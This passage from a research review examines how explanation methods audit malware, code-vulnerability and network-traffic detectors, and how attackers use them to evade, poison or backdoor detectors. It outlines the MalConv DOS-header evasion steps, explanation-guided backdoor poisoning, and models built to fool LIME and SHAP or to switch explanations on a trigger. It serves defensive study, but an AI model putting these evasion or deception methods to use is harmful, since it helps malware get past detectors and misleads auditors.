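| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JavaScript elements | Malicious | 6.0% | 88.0% |
| Trailers | Malicious | 89.3% | 97.7% |
| Average page position | Malicious | 100% | 100% |
| Fonts | Harmless | 98.4% | 20.8% |

The page position can't separate the two classes, because every file has it. It probably scores high because integrated gradients compares each file with an all-zero baseline, which no real PDF resembles. Its high score is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The font count is a better lead for an attacker, who can easily add fonts to a malicious file.

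Explanations of the Android detector Drebin+ attributed its malware verdicts to sensible features, including the permission to send text messages and a call that reads the SIM card's country. They attributed its harmless verdicts to less convincing features, including the touchscreen, the internet permission and the LAUNCHER entry, which Warnecke and colleagues note are common in malware too. The baseline may be responsible, as it was for LAUNCHER's large attribution in the earlier example from Melis and colleagues.

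The explanations for VulDeePecker, which looks for security flaws in source code, highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs. The researchers suspected that the network had memorised peculiarities of its training data. VulDeePecker also reads only 50 tokens of each snippet, which often cuts off code that a person would need to recognise the flaw.

DAMD, the network that reads Android instructions, did best. In every member of the GoldDream malware family, the explanations highlighted the same sequence of instructions, part of a routine that intercepts text messages and phone calls and saves them to files, which the malware later sends to a server. The network had found code that was actually malicious. That doesn't make DAMD hard to evade, since an attacker might be able to rewrite the routine to do the same thing with different instructions.

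Warnecke and colleagues say in their introduction that they found features unrelated to security in all four tasks, but they describe none for DAMD. They also did not check whether changing the trailers or punctuation they suspected would change the verdicts. Their deletion tests do show that the features integrated gradients ranks highest affect the score as a group.

### Header bytes in Windows programs

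Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, followed up their explanations with an experiment. They studied MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program. It converts each byte into eight learned numbers, looks for patterns in neighbouring bytes and flags the file if the final score is at least 0.5. The public version they used reads up to one megabyte.

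They explained the network's verdicts with integrated gradients, using an empty file as the baseline. An empty file, which reaches the network as a long run of a special padding value, produced no response. They also considered a file full of zero bytes, but the network gave it a 20% chance of being malware. They then averaged the eight attributions for each byte and added up the results for each part of the program.

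The code section had a large share of the total. The COFF header and the optional header, the parts of the file header that tell Windows how to load the program, had even larger shares. The paper's abstract states that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections, but the code section's large share doesn't support that.

The explanations also assigned importance to the DOS header, a remnant of an older operating system at the start of every Windows program. Windows uses only the letters "MZ" at the beginning of this header and a number at position 60 that points to the real header. The 58 bytes in between have no function, so an attacker can change them without affecting the program.

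The attack changes those 58 bytes in rounds:

1. It computes the gradient of the malice score with respect to the eight numbers that represent each byte.
2. For each of the 58 positions, it finds the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. It replaces the byte with the one whose eight numbers lie closest to that direction.
4. It stops when the score falls below 0.5 or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

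The attack got 52 of 60 malicious programs past MalConv. This confirms that bytes with no function can determine whether MalConv flags a file. The result is weaker evidence that the explanations located the weakness, because the attack didn't change the parts of the header with the highest attributions. Demetrio and colleagues chose to alter the DOS header because Windows ignores most of it. Earlier attacks had also evaded MalConv without using explanations, by adding bytes to the end of the file.

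A control would be to run the same attack on 58 other unused bytes, outside the header. If that also got 52 of the 60 programs past the detector, the header would matter no more than those other bytes. The earlier attacks had to change many more bytes, which suggests that the header matters more than the end of the file, but those attacks also differed in other ways.

The detector's operator can easily repair this weakness by replacing the DOS header with a standard one before scanning the file. Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are looking into changes that are harder to spot, such as filling the gaps that compilers leave between functions. Replacing the header wouldn't stop attacks that use those changes.

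### Turning network detectors into decision trees

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, the surrogate-tree tool that later exposed the planted difference in packing. Trustee builds many trees from samples of the data, prunes each to the few branches that cover the most inputs, and then selects the tree that agrees best with the others. The researchers applied it to seven published models, and the trees matched the models' outputs with a fidelity of at least 0.99 in every case.

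One neural network distinguishes traffic that passes through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic by reading the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Its designers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all of the model's test classifications with a decision tree that checks only bytes 43, 47 and 49.

Jacobs and colleagues examined the recordings to find out what these bytes meant. The ordinary sessions all began with an Ethernet header, which contains the machines' hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN sessions lacked one, so the fields that followed were in different positions. Byte 49 was the protocol number in most VPN sessions, almost always 6 or 17, while in ordinary sessions it was part of a hardware address. The network could therefore tell the classes apart by how the recordings had been saved.

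They then changed the bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble those in ordinary sessions. The F1 score in the table combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the model detects. A perfect score is 1.

| Bytes changed | Average F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
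| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes made no difference to the network, though it would have made a network that worked like the tree misclassify every VPN session. The tree had matched the network's verdicts perfectly, but the network didn't need those three bytes because the shifted headers gave it many others to use. Changing all of the first 128 bytes reduced its accuracy to about that of a coin flip, so the tree had still led the researchers to inspect the right part of the recordings.

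The second model is a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a public collection of staged attacks. One of them is Heartbleed, in which an attacker sends a server a message with a false length and the server replies with private data from its memory. The full tree had 899 nodes. When it was pruned to three branches, its first split tested whether the server's largest packet exceeded roughly 12,000 bytes, and this alone separated Heartbleed from everything else.

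That rule looks sensible because the attack works by provoking an oversized reply. But when Jacobs and colleagues removed the feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. Both values were unusually high in the recordings because the attacker had kept the connection open between messages. When the researchers used the same attack tool to produce 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks but closed the connection after each theft, the forest detected none of them.

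This is a serious failure, because an attacker loses nothing by closing the connection. It also contradicts the tree. The largest packets in the new attacks were similar in size to those in the old ones, so by the tree's first rule the forest should have caught them. As with the VPN model, the surrogate's predictions matched the original's on the collected data but differed when the researchers changed the inputs.

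A third model, nPrintML, represents the headers of a connection's first five packets as 4,480 features, nearly all of them single bits. It achieved an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. The top of the surrogate tree tested bits of the "time to live", a counter that the sender sets and each router lowers by one. The staged attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter revealed where a packet came from. Different operating systems also start the counter at different values, which helped the model separate one attack from another.

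Jacobs and colleagues then tested the model on 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, using another intrusion detector's alerts as labels. The average F1 score dropped to 0.282. The model found none of the 1,344 denial-of-service connections, which are meant to overload a server, and only 14% of the port scans, which look for open services. The tree explains the missed port scans, because it shows that the model recognised scans by the absence of a second packet, and most of the scans on the campus had one. The other failures are harder to interpret, since traffic from a new network differs from the training data in many ways besides the counter.

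The remaining four models identify operating systems, smart devices or unusual traffic, or choose the quality of streamed video. Jacobs and colleagues found evidence or hints of similar problems in all four. They selected models with public code and data, and caution that their findings are not representative of the field.

### How common such faults are

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, tried to measure how common these faults are. They checked 30 papers, published over ten years at the four leading security conferences, for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read every paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the mistakes.

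"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" found clear evidence of shortcuts in 20% of the papers it reviewed. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and often couldn't tell whether a model used shortcuts if its designers hadn't tried to explain its decisions. Unrepresentative data, a frequent cause of shortcuts, was at least partly a problem in 90% of them. The paper recommends explanation methods for finding shortcuts, but most of its four case studies relied on simpler checks.

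In the first case, Arp, Quiring and colleagues used Drebin's features to train a linear model on harmless Android apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores. Researchers often end up with this mixture because most of the available malware comes from those stores. One of the model's five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so it had partly learned to recognise the store. Finding this took no special tool, because anyone can read a linear model's weights.

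They then replaced the Chinese malware with malware from Google Play and retrained the model. The share of malware it detected fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Malware that gets into Google Play may simply be harder to detect, which could explain part of the drop.

The second case was VulDeePecker, for which they combined three kinds of evidence. They sorted code snippets by hand and noticed that some buffer sizes appeared almost only in code without flaws. Of 116 buffers with room for 32 characters, 115 were in code without flaws, while 74% of all snippets had no flaws. But VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders such as INT1, so the network never receives the actual sizes.

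The explanations highlighted the placeholders. Layer-wise relevance propagation ranked INT1 among the ten most important tokens in 70.8% of the snippets, and the opening bracket in 61.1%. These tokens are common in both classes of code. Arp, Quiring and colleagues concluded that the network relied on combinations of artefacts.

The most convincing evidence came from a linear model that uses only runs of three tokens. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.9%, it found 96.3% of the flawed snippets, while VulDeePecker found 81.8% with 18 times as many parameters. A model can therefore do well on this data without analysing how a program works. This doesn't prove that VulDeePecker also relies on short token runs, but its test results are no evidence that it uses anything more.

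The third case concerned two systems that identify a programmer from source code. Their training data came from a programming contest in which many participants pasted the same personal template into every solution, including parts they never used. Removing unused code from the test files reduced accuracy by 48%. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level. The systems had relied heavily on the templates, although the remaining code was enough to identify programmers almost as accurately.

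The fourth case involved Kitsune, a detector that uses a group of neural networks and 115 features to find unusual traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows detected 99.6% of a simulated infection, while Kitsune detected 88.2%. The infection was so conspicuous in the recording that detecting it was a poor test of either method. Jacobs and colleagues later examined Kitsune with Trustee and reached a similar conclusion.

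### Encrypted traffic: deleting and randomising fields

Many recent audits concern classifiers of encrypted traffic, some of which separate malware from harmless traffic and some of which identify the website or app behind a connection. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, tested two well-known neural networks, ET-BERT and YaTC, without any explanation tool. In 348 experiments, they deleted or randomised parts of the data, retrained the networks and measured their accuracy at telling ten websites apart. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

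The table shows accuracy averaged over different ways of preparing the data. The last three rows cover only preparations that can isolate the encrypted content.

| What the network received | ET-BERT | YaTC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Everything, with addresses and port numbers randomised | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Only the encrypted content | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Random bytes in place of the encrypted content | 0.12 | 0.30 |
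| One repeated byte in place of the encrypted content | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Both networks' designers had suggested that the networks could find patterns in encrypted content. But both worked just as well with random bytes in its place, and YaTC did even better with a single repeated byte, which left only the content's length to learn from. An attribution method could have highlighted some encrypted bytes, but it would not have shown as directly that their values were useless.

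Wickramasinghe and colleagues also identified fields that reveal which connection a packet belongs to. For example, a connection's sequence numbers start at a random value and count up from there, so their leading digits hardly change. If packets from one connection are in both the training and the test data, a network can identify the connection and assign the label it learned for it. When they prepared the data as the designers had and randomised all the suspect fields, ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.59 and YaTC's from 0.93 to 0.68.

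Other work supports this finding. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, re-examined networks of this type that had reported accuracies of up to 98%, and found that they perform poorly without shortcuts. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) also cites evidence that splitting data packet by packet inflates accuracy.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues made an even simpler check by counting how many sessions in the popular test collections were encrypted. In ISCXVPN2016, the source of the VPN recordings whose flaws Trustee exposed, 98.9% of sessions were unencrypted. In USTC-TFC2016, a collection of malware and harmless traffic, the figure was 94.7%.

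A retrained network can switch to other fields, so these figures measure how much useful information remains, not what the original network relied on. The difference is clear in the programmer-identification case, where the loss was 48% before retraining and 6–7% after it.

### Searching the data without a model

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, object that explanation tools like Trustee only reveal what one particular model has learned. Their tool, BiasSeeker, examines the data directly and ranks each field by how much it reveals about the label. The measure is adjusted mutual information:

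AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

I(X; Y) is the information that field X gives about label Y, and E[I] is the amount expected by chance. H is entropy, a measure of how much a quantity varies. The result is about 0 for a useless field and 1 for a field that determines the label and contains no other information. An expert then decides which of the highest-scoring fields have no plausible connection to the class. Wang and colleagues applied the method to 19 public datasets, including several of malware traffic.

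The PDF collection shows how searching the data differs from explaining the model. Half of the files are malicious, so the percentages in the first table give an AMI of about 0.57 for JavaScript and 0.02 for trailers. A search would rank JavaScript near the top and probably leave out trailers. Only an explanation could reveal that the trained network gives weight to trailers.

The method can also miss shortcuts that combine fields. In a combination like the two coin flips described earlier, each field would have an AMI of zero. Such combinations are an exception to Wang and colleagues' argument that any field a model exploits must carry some information about the label.

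### When an explanation tool helps

Explanation tools have remained more important in audits of vulnerability detectors. *UntrustVul* (2025) cites several studies in which researchers examined explanations manually and found that the detectors often relied on variable names, keywords and punctuation instead of the cause of the flaw. This matches what two teams saw in VulDeePecker. *UntrustVul* tries to find untrustworthy predictions automatically. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) proposes a more systematic approach that lists genuine and spurious code features and measures how much each kind affects a detector.

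The difference between the two areas probably comes from what auditors know in advance. Network engineers can list the header fields that have nothing to do with a website or an attack, then randomise them to measure their effect directly. No such list exists for source code, because a bracket or a number may matter in one program and not in another, so an explanation can help narrow the search. Explanations also helped with nPrintML, where the revealing bits were hidden among 4,480 features.

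### Missed faults and incomplete repairs

The audits show that explanations sometimes reveal a real weakness, but not how often they do. Researchers have little reason to publish an audit that finds nothing, and nobody can count the faults that audits miss. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that a model isn't trustworthy just because Trustee finds no problem.

Auditors are also more likely to notice a brittle feature if it looks absurd than if it makes sense. For example, the Heartbleed detector's tree began with the size of the server's reply, which is closely related to how the attack works, so an auditor who stopped there might have approved the detector. Jacobs and colleagues found the weakness by removing that feature, looking at the recordings and creating new attacks.

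Most of these experiments also did not measure resistance to attackers. Moving nPrintML to a campus network or giving ET-BERT random addresses tests whether a model works under new conditions, and a model that passes may still be easy to evade. Demetrio and colleagues came closest to testing evasion, since their attack searched for changes that would get working malware past the detector.

Finding and removing a shortcut may also not fix a detector, because other shortcuts can work almost as well. Jacobs and colleagues deleted the time-to-live bits from nPrintML's data, retrained the model, and repeated this with the next most prominent features. When only the bits of one optional header field were left, the model still reached an F1 score of 0.990 on the same collection.

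Collecting better data may be more effective than deleting features. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes three rounds of data collection, after each of which the researchers used Trustee to check the trained models. In the first round, the models relied on the time-to-live counter. LIME and SHAP gave results consistent with this but were not enough to confirm it. In the second round, the models relied instead on the size of the receiving buffer that one side announces when a connection opens. The researchers considered this another shortcut and collected data again. The decision trees that Trustee produced after the third round showed no obvious shortcuts, though the researchers could not guarantee that none remained.

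## Experiments in which attackers use explanations or corrupt them

A list of the features that lead a detector to classify a file as malicious also shows an attacker what to change to evade it. Nadeem and colleagues therefore count adversaries, along with analysts and designers, among the users of explanation methods in security. To measure how much such a list helps, researchers have to run the same attack with and without it, and few have done so.

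The comparison matters most when the attacker knows the model's parameters, because that attacker can compute gradients directly. Explanations from gradient times input or integrated gradients add little to these. An attacker who can only submit files and read the verdicts can learn more from an explanation.

### Evading Windows malware detectors

In *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) attacked a boosted-tree detector that uses the 2,381 features of the EMBER collection. Their attacker can query the detector but doesn't know what kind of model it is. The attacker therefore trains a substitute neural network for the same task and uses explanations of its verdicts to decide which features to change first. As a control, they repeated the attack with the features ranked at random. The table gives the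 share of malware that got past the detector, with the average number of changed features in brackets.

| What the substitute shares with the detector | Integrated gradients | SHAP | Random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data and features | 37.7% (3.5) | 37.7% (3.5) | 36.4% (4.1) |
| Features only | 34.6% (3.8) | 35.1% (3.8) | 11.5% (3.6) |
| About a third of the features | 34.2% (3.9) | 34.4% (3.9) | 0.1% (7.9) |

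In the first row, the explanations added just over one percentage point and saved less than one change per file. In the other two rows, they added about 23 and 34 points, which Rosenberg and colleagues take as proof of the explanations' value under realistic conditions. That conclusion is hard to accept in full, because the success of the control, a random ranking, fell by two thirds between the first row and the second. A random ranking doesn't depend on the substitute's training data, so its success should hardly have fallen, and the researchers don't explain why it did.

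They also report that the substitute and the detector rank features almost identically when they share data and features, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation drops to between 0.64 and 0.68 when they share about a third of the features. If this is right, attackers can learn which features rank highest in a hidden detector from a model of their own. But three of the four explanation methods need gradients, which boosted trees lack, and the researchers don't say how they ranked the detector's own features.

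Rosenberg and colleagues report that an earlier attack without explanations, in which a program learned by trial and error which edits to make, succeeded less than 25% of the time on the same data and type of detector. That attack also used different edits, such as packing the whole file, so the difference in success may not be due to explanations. Rosenberg and colleagues chose edits that Windows should ignore, but they report no test of whether the altered malware still ran.

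Sun, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Instance Attack*, used a more informative control. They attacked MalConv, whose reliance on the file header Demetrio and colleagues had exploited, and AvastNet. Both are neural networks that read raw bytes. The attacker had unlimited queries but no access to the parameters. Like LIME, the method fits a linear model to the detector's scores for altered copies of one file to find which blocks of the file matter. The edits rearrange parts of the program without changing what it does, and put new content in the gaps.

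| How the researchers chose the edits | Success against MalConv | Success against AvastNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random places, random content | 3 of 68 files (4%) | 4 of 72 files (6%) |
| Random places, content that the explanations had given a high weight | Up to 24% | Up to 39% |
| Both places and content from the explanations | Up to 59% | Up to 45% |

Most of the gain against AvastNet came from the content rather than from knowing where to put it. The rows aren't exactly comparable, because the last one covers only code edits, while the random edits also moved data. Even so, the gap between the first and last rows is good evidence that explanations help an attacker who can only query the detector. The full attack, which edited both code and data, did better than two other black-box attacks and worse than one that used the networks' gradients. This fits the idea that explanations partly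 make up for missing gradients. Sun and colleagues also ran ten altered malware files in a sandbox, and nine still worked.

*Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs* (Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta, 2026) tests an attacker with full access to the detector. The detector turns a program into a sequence of 16 function calls and classifies it with RoBERTa, a transformer language model. The attacker uses integrated gradients, an explanation method, to find the calls that count as signs of malice, and gives each one an invented name.

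Wheeler and colleagues report success rates close to 100% against a detector built from 9,579 files, and 94% against one built from 148,277. These figures exclude malware in which the explanation marked no call as suspicious, because the attack had nothing to change there. Over all 2,500 malicious samples in each trial, average success was 88–91% on the small dataset and 62–70% on the large one, depending on the number of rounds. With the exclusion, the averages for the large dataset range from 85% to 97%, but none of them is 94%.

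The excluded samples made up 24–31% of the malware in the large dataset. Wheeler and colleagues suspect that the way they added up attributions caused the exclusions. RoBERTa splits a function name into fragments, and summing the attributions for the whole name can hide a fragment that strongly suggests malice.

This study had no control. The detector's input was only 16 calls, so renaming calls at random might also have changed its verdict often. The researchers tested the attack only in feature space, with an attacker who already had the gradients, and did not build any working programs. They argue that someone with the source code could get the same sequence by moving functions into a separate library, but concede that moving many of them might break the program.

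### Checking successful attacks against explanations

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, tested whether attacks that use no explanations change the features that matter to the classifier's verdict. They trained seven malware detectors and one classifier of handwritten digits. Five of the detectors used 1,549 features that record what a program does in a sandbox, and two used EMBER's features. The attacks added features to malware, or raised their values, until the verdict changed.

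Amich and Eshete explained every altered sample, using LIME for malware and SHAP for digits, and counted how many of the changed features pushed towards the wrong verdict. On average, most of the changes pushed that way in 55% of samples. An average of 36% of the changes pushed towards the correct verdict, so according to the explanations the attacker would have done better without them.

The attack then used explanations to find the features that supported the correct verdict, and changed only those. The accuracy columns show the share of altered samples that each model still classified correctly.

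| Model | Changes that pushed the wrong way in the unguided attack | Accuracy after the unguided attack | Accuracy after the guided attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, sandbox features | 33% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, sandbox features | 39% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Random forest, sandbox features | 61% | 18.6% | 0% |
| Decision tree, sandbox features | 38% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Extra trees (a variant of random forest), sandbox features | 55% | 16.3% | 0% |
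| Boosted trees, EMBER | 7% | 56.1% | 27.2% |
| Neural network, EMBER | 5% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Neural network, digits | 49% | 33.1% | 24.7% |

In a direct comparison of the attack with and without explanations, guidance from the explanations helped the attacker, lowering accuracy by 13.4 points on average. The reason is less clear. If misdirected changes had been limiting the attack, guidance should have helped most where they were most common. Instead, it helped most against the boosted trees, where only 7% of the changes had been misdirected. Against the random forest, the guided attack always succeeded, even though 51% of its changes were still misdirected according to LIME.

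Either those changes were useless and the remaining ones were enough, or LIME was wrong about them. Amich and Eshete accept that errors and instability in LIME and SHAP may explain some of their odd results, so their 55% measures the attack and the explanation method together. They also worked only in feature space and built no functioning malware.

### Poisoning the training data

Attackers can also interfere with a detector's training. Security companies often train detectors on files that the public submits to shared collections, where antivirus engines supply the labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied a backdoor attack in which the attacker submits harmless files that all contain the same unusual combination of feature values. The engines correctly label these files harmless, so the attacker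 doesn't have to tamper with any labels. The detector learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmlessness, and the attacker later adds it to malware to evade detection.

The attacker uses SHAP to help choose the features and values. The last column of the table covers only malware that a clean detector would have caught.

| Detector | What the attacker could do | Poisoned share of training data | Marked malware still detected |
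| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, EMBER | Change any 8 features, with full access | 1% | Under 3% |
| Neural network, EMBER | Change any 32 features, with full access | 1% | 5% |
| Boosted trees, EMBER | Change 17 editable features, with queries only | 1% | 45% |
| Random forest, PDF files | Change 30 editable features | 1.5% | 21% |
| Linear model, Drebin's features | Add 30 hardware or permission entries, chosen with a substitute model | 2% | 43% |

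The first two rows are feature-space results. The others are closer to what an attacker could do, because Severi and colleagues changed only features they could edit in a real file. They also ran marked Windows programs in a sandbox. The harmless programs kept their label, but only 61–66% of the malicious ones still behaved maliciously. Others were too large to mark, and overall up to 47% of the malware was usable. An attacker can discard the failures, so this is less of an obstacle than it seems.

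The study has a gap similar to the one in Wheeler and colleagues' work. Its main experiments don't compare choosing features with SHAP to choosing them at random or by the importance scores that tree models produce as a by-product of training. The experiments show that backdoors work against malware detectors, but not how much of that success depends on the explanations.

The same kind of information helped the defender. Severi and colleagues tried to filter out the poisoned files with an isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for unusual data points. Using all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. When they restricted it to the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 poisoned files from two of the three versions of the attack and restored detection to over 99%. It also discarded 11,000 to 15,000 of the 300,000 harmless files.

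The third version copies combinations that already occur in harmless files, and the filter caught fewer than 4% of its poisoned files. But it was also much weaker. When it used the 17 editable features, the two Windows detectors still caught 83% and 85% of the marked malware. Another filter raised the neural network's detection rate to 97% but did not raise the boosted trees' rate.

### Corrupting the explanation

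An attacker who knows that a designer or analyst relies on explanations may try to falsify them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) surveys such attacks. It distinguishes attackers who alter the input, the model or the whole system that produces verdicts and explanations, and it sorts the attacks by how they affect the verdict and the explanation. The last column applies these categories to malware.

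| Verdict | Explanation | What this could mean for a malware detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed | Kept | Malware passes, and a check for odd explanations finds nothing |
| Kept | Changed | The detector flags the malware but gives the analyst the wrong reasons |
| Changed | Changed | Malware passes with false evidence that it is harmless |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, altered pictures so that a classifier gave a wrong answer while the heat map explaining it matched one the attacker had chosen. They suspect that this works because an explanation describes only part of what the classifier does, so an attacker can manipulate the answer and the heat map separately. To test the idea, they picked wrong answers and heat maps at random and searched for pictures that produced both. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems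 with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes an attack of this kind, also on pictures, that needs no gradients.

These results don't carry over directly to files and code, where the attacker can't make thousands of tiny changes and the program has to keep working. An attacker can evade the five-feature Android detector by adding the graphics library and the settings screen, but both additions then appear in the gradient-times-input explanation. The attacker can't hide them, because the explanation of a linear detector is exact. A neural network with thousands of features gives the attacker more opportunity to make the explanation misleading, but how much more depends on which edits are possible.

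Attackers may also not need to keep the explanation normal, because analysts read explanations of alerts, and malware that evades the detector doesn't raise an alert. The first row of the table therefore matters mainly where software checks explanations automatically. The second row is a greater danger to a designer, who might repair a feature that played no part in the verdict. There is little evidence that attackers can mislead designers this way with working malware.

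Attacks that alter the model carry over to security classifiers more easily, since the attacker doesn't need to make many small changes to a file. LIME and SHAP both query the model on artificial copies of the input. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that recognise these copies. The classifiers apply a biased rule to real records but an unbiased one to the copies, so the explanation shows the unbiased rule. *SHLIME* (2025), which looks for a countermeasure, reprints their results for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants.

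A dishonest vendor could probably do the same with a malware detector. Copies of an app with randomly chosen features deleted look unlike real apps, so they should be easy to recognise. The vendor could then use these unrealistic mixtures, which Mohseni and colleagues criticised in SHAP, to deceive customers and outside auditors. Designers who examine their own detector have no reason to build in such a trick, although they could inherit one with a model they download.

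Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, combines attacks on explanations with backdoors. The tampered model gives correct verdicts and ordinary explanations until a trigger appears in the input, and then gives the verdict and explanation the attacker chose. One case study applies the attack to Android malware detection with Drebin.

Defences against one of these attackers can help another. Requiring similar inputs to get similar explanations stops an attacker from changing the explanation with a small edit, but Noppel and Wressnegger point out that it helps an attacker who wants to change the verdict and keep the explanation. Requiring the explanation to change whenever the verdict does would stop that attacker but help one who wants to change both. Noppel and Wressnegger found few defences designed for attacks on explanations. Two of their results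 on how guarantees relate to one another assume inputs that vary continuously, so they may not hold for features that are only present or absent.

### Who gains more from the same insight

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that people who call for more interpretable classifiers should consider the added risk of evasion. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because their attacker explained a substitute model instead of the detector itself, so keeping the detector opaque would not have stopped the attack. Publishing an explanation with every verdict would save attackers the trouble of training a substitute. This is a reason to show explanations only to the owner's analysts and designers, but not a reason for designers to do without them.

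The attacker's main advantage is needing only one weakness, while a designer has to find every weakness that matters and can't be sure that none is left. The same weakness may also work many times. In 2019, researchers used a single trick to get a range of malware past a commercial antivirus product.

Mistakes in an explanation also do more harm to a designer than to an attacker, so LIME can be accurate enough for an attack and still too unreliable for planning a repair. An attacker who changes the wrong feature sees that the detector still flags the file and tries another feature or file. A designer who trusts the same explanation may delete a useful feature and leave the real weakness in place, and may not find out until someone exploits it.

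Before release, however, only the designer is certain to have the parameters and the training data, so the designer can run the attacks in this section first, without guessing at the model. The designer can also change the features, the data and the training, while the attacker can usually change only files. Even with explanations and the best substitute, more than 60% of the malware in the Rosenberg study failed to evade detection.

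Successful attacks in that study changed fewer than four features on average, so a designer who had run them before release would have had a short list of features to work on. None of the detectors attacked in the evasion studies had been repaired in this way, so those studies measure how much explanations help an attacker when the defender has not used them.

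## Defences that use explanations, and how they held up under attack

Some defences use explanations automatically. They may compute an explanation for every input and reject inputs whose explanations look unusual, or train the model with a penalty for relying on the wrong features. Designers can also read the explanations to find a fault, remove it and retrain the detector. An adaptive attack is the most important test of these defences, as it is for any claim of robustness.

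### Detecting altered faces

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, set out to detect pictures that someone has altered to fool a face-recognition network. They assumed that the network recognises an ordinary photograph by features a person could name, such as the eyes and nose, and that an altered picture fools it through neurons with no such meaning. Their method, AmI, has five steps:

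1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and note which neurons change by more than the median for their layer.
2. Copy the original nose into other faces, and note which neurons change by no more than the median.
3. Keep the neurons that pass both tests, and do the same for the mouth and each eye.
4. Make a second copy of the network in which these neurons respond more strongly and highly active other neurons respond more weakly.
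5. Run both networks on every new picture, and reject the picture if they name different people.

To strengthen a neuron with activity v, AmI replaces v with

v′ = εv + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ)))v

where σ is the standard deviation among the selected neurons, ε is 1.15 and β is 60. A smaller β means a larger boost.

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack. On average, it detected 94% of the altered pictures, and it wrongly rejected 9.91% of ordinary ones. Feature squeezing, an earlier method that simplifies a picture and checks whether the network's answer changes, detected 55% and wrongly rejected 23.3%. Tao and colleagues also left out the neurons for one facial feature at a time. This barely affected detection but roughly doubled or tripled the false alarms. They did not try strengthening randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of the detection depended on the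 neurons' link to facial features.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) found that AmI is not robust. The attack chose a wrong person at random and altered the picture until the original network confidently named that person. It did not take AmI into account when altering the picture. If AmI rejected the result, the attack started again with another person. It eventually succeeded on every picture, with a median of 25 attempts, so AmI's detection rate was 0%. AmI's false-alarm rate was 9.9%. Carlini expected an attack designed specifically against AmI to be much more efficient.

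The 94% and the 0% are compatible because Tao and colleagues measured how often AmI stops a single picture, while Carlini measured whether it stops an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that each had about a 2.7% chance, so AmI would still have stopped about 97% of individual attempts. Tao and colleagues reported 97–100% for a similar attack. Malware authors can also keep trying if they have a copy of the detector or can query it without limit.

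### The dispute over AmI's settings

Two later papers defended AmI in part. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) objected in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* that Carlini had counted only the pictures on which both networks made the same mistake. This objection is weak because those are exactly the pictures an attacker is looking for.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) also found that AmI depended heavily on β. With the published value of 60, it detected only 19–66% of altered pictures in the six tests they repeated. They could reproduce the original figures only by choosing β separately for each type of attack, with values from 8 to 19, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack is coming.

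With β set to 5, AmI detected the pictures that had evaded it in the repeat of Carlini's attack. The table shows the results for the other pictures.

| β | Flagged, of the pictures that fooled the original network | Flagged, of the pictures that it still recognised correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 4,251 |
| 5 | 1,320 of 1,320 | 4,948 of 5,385 |

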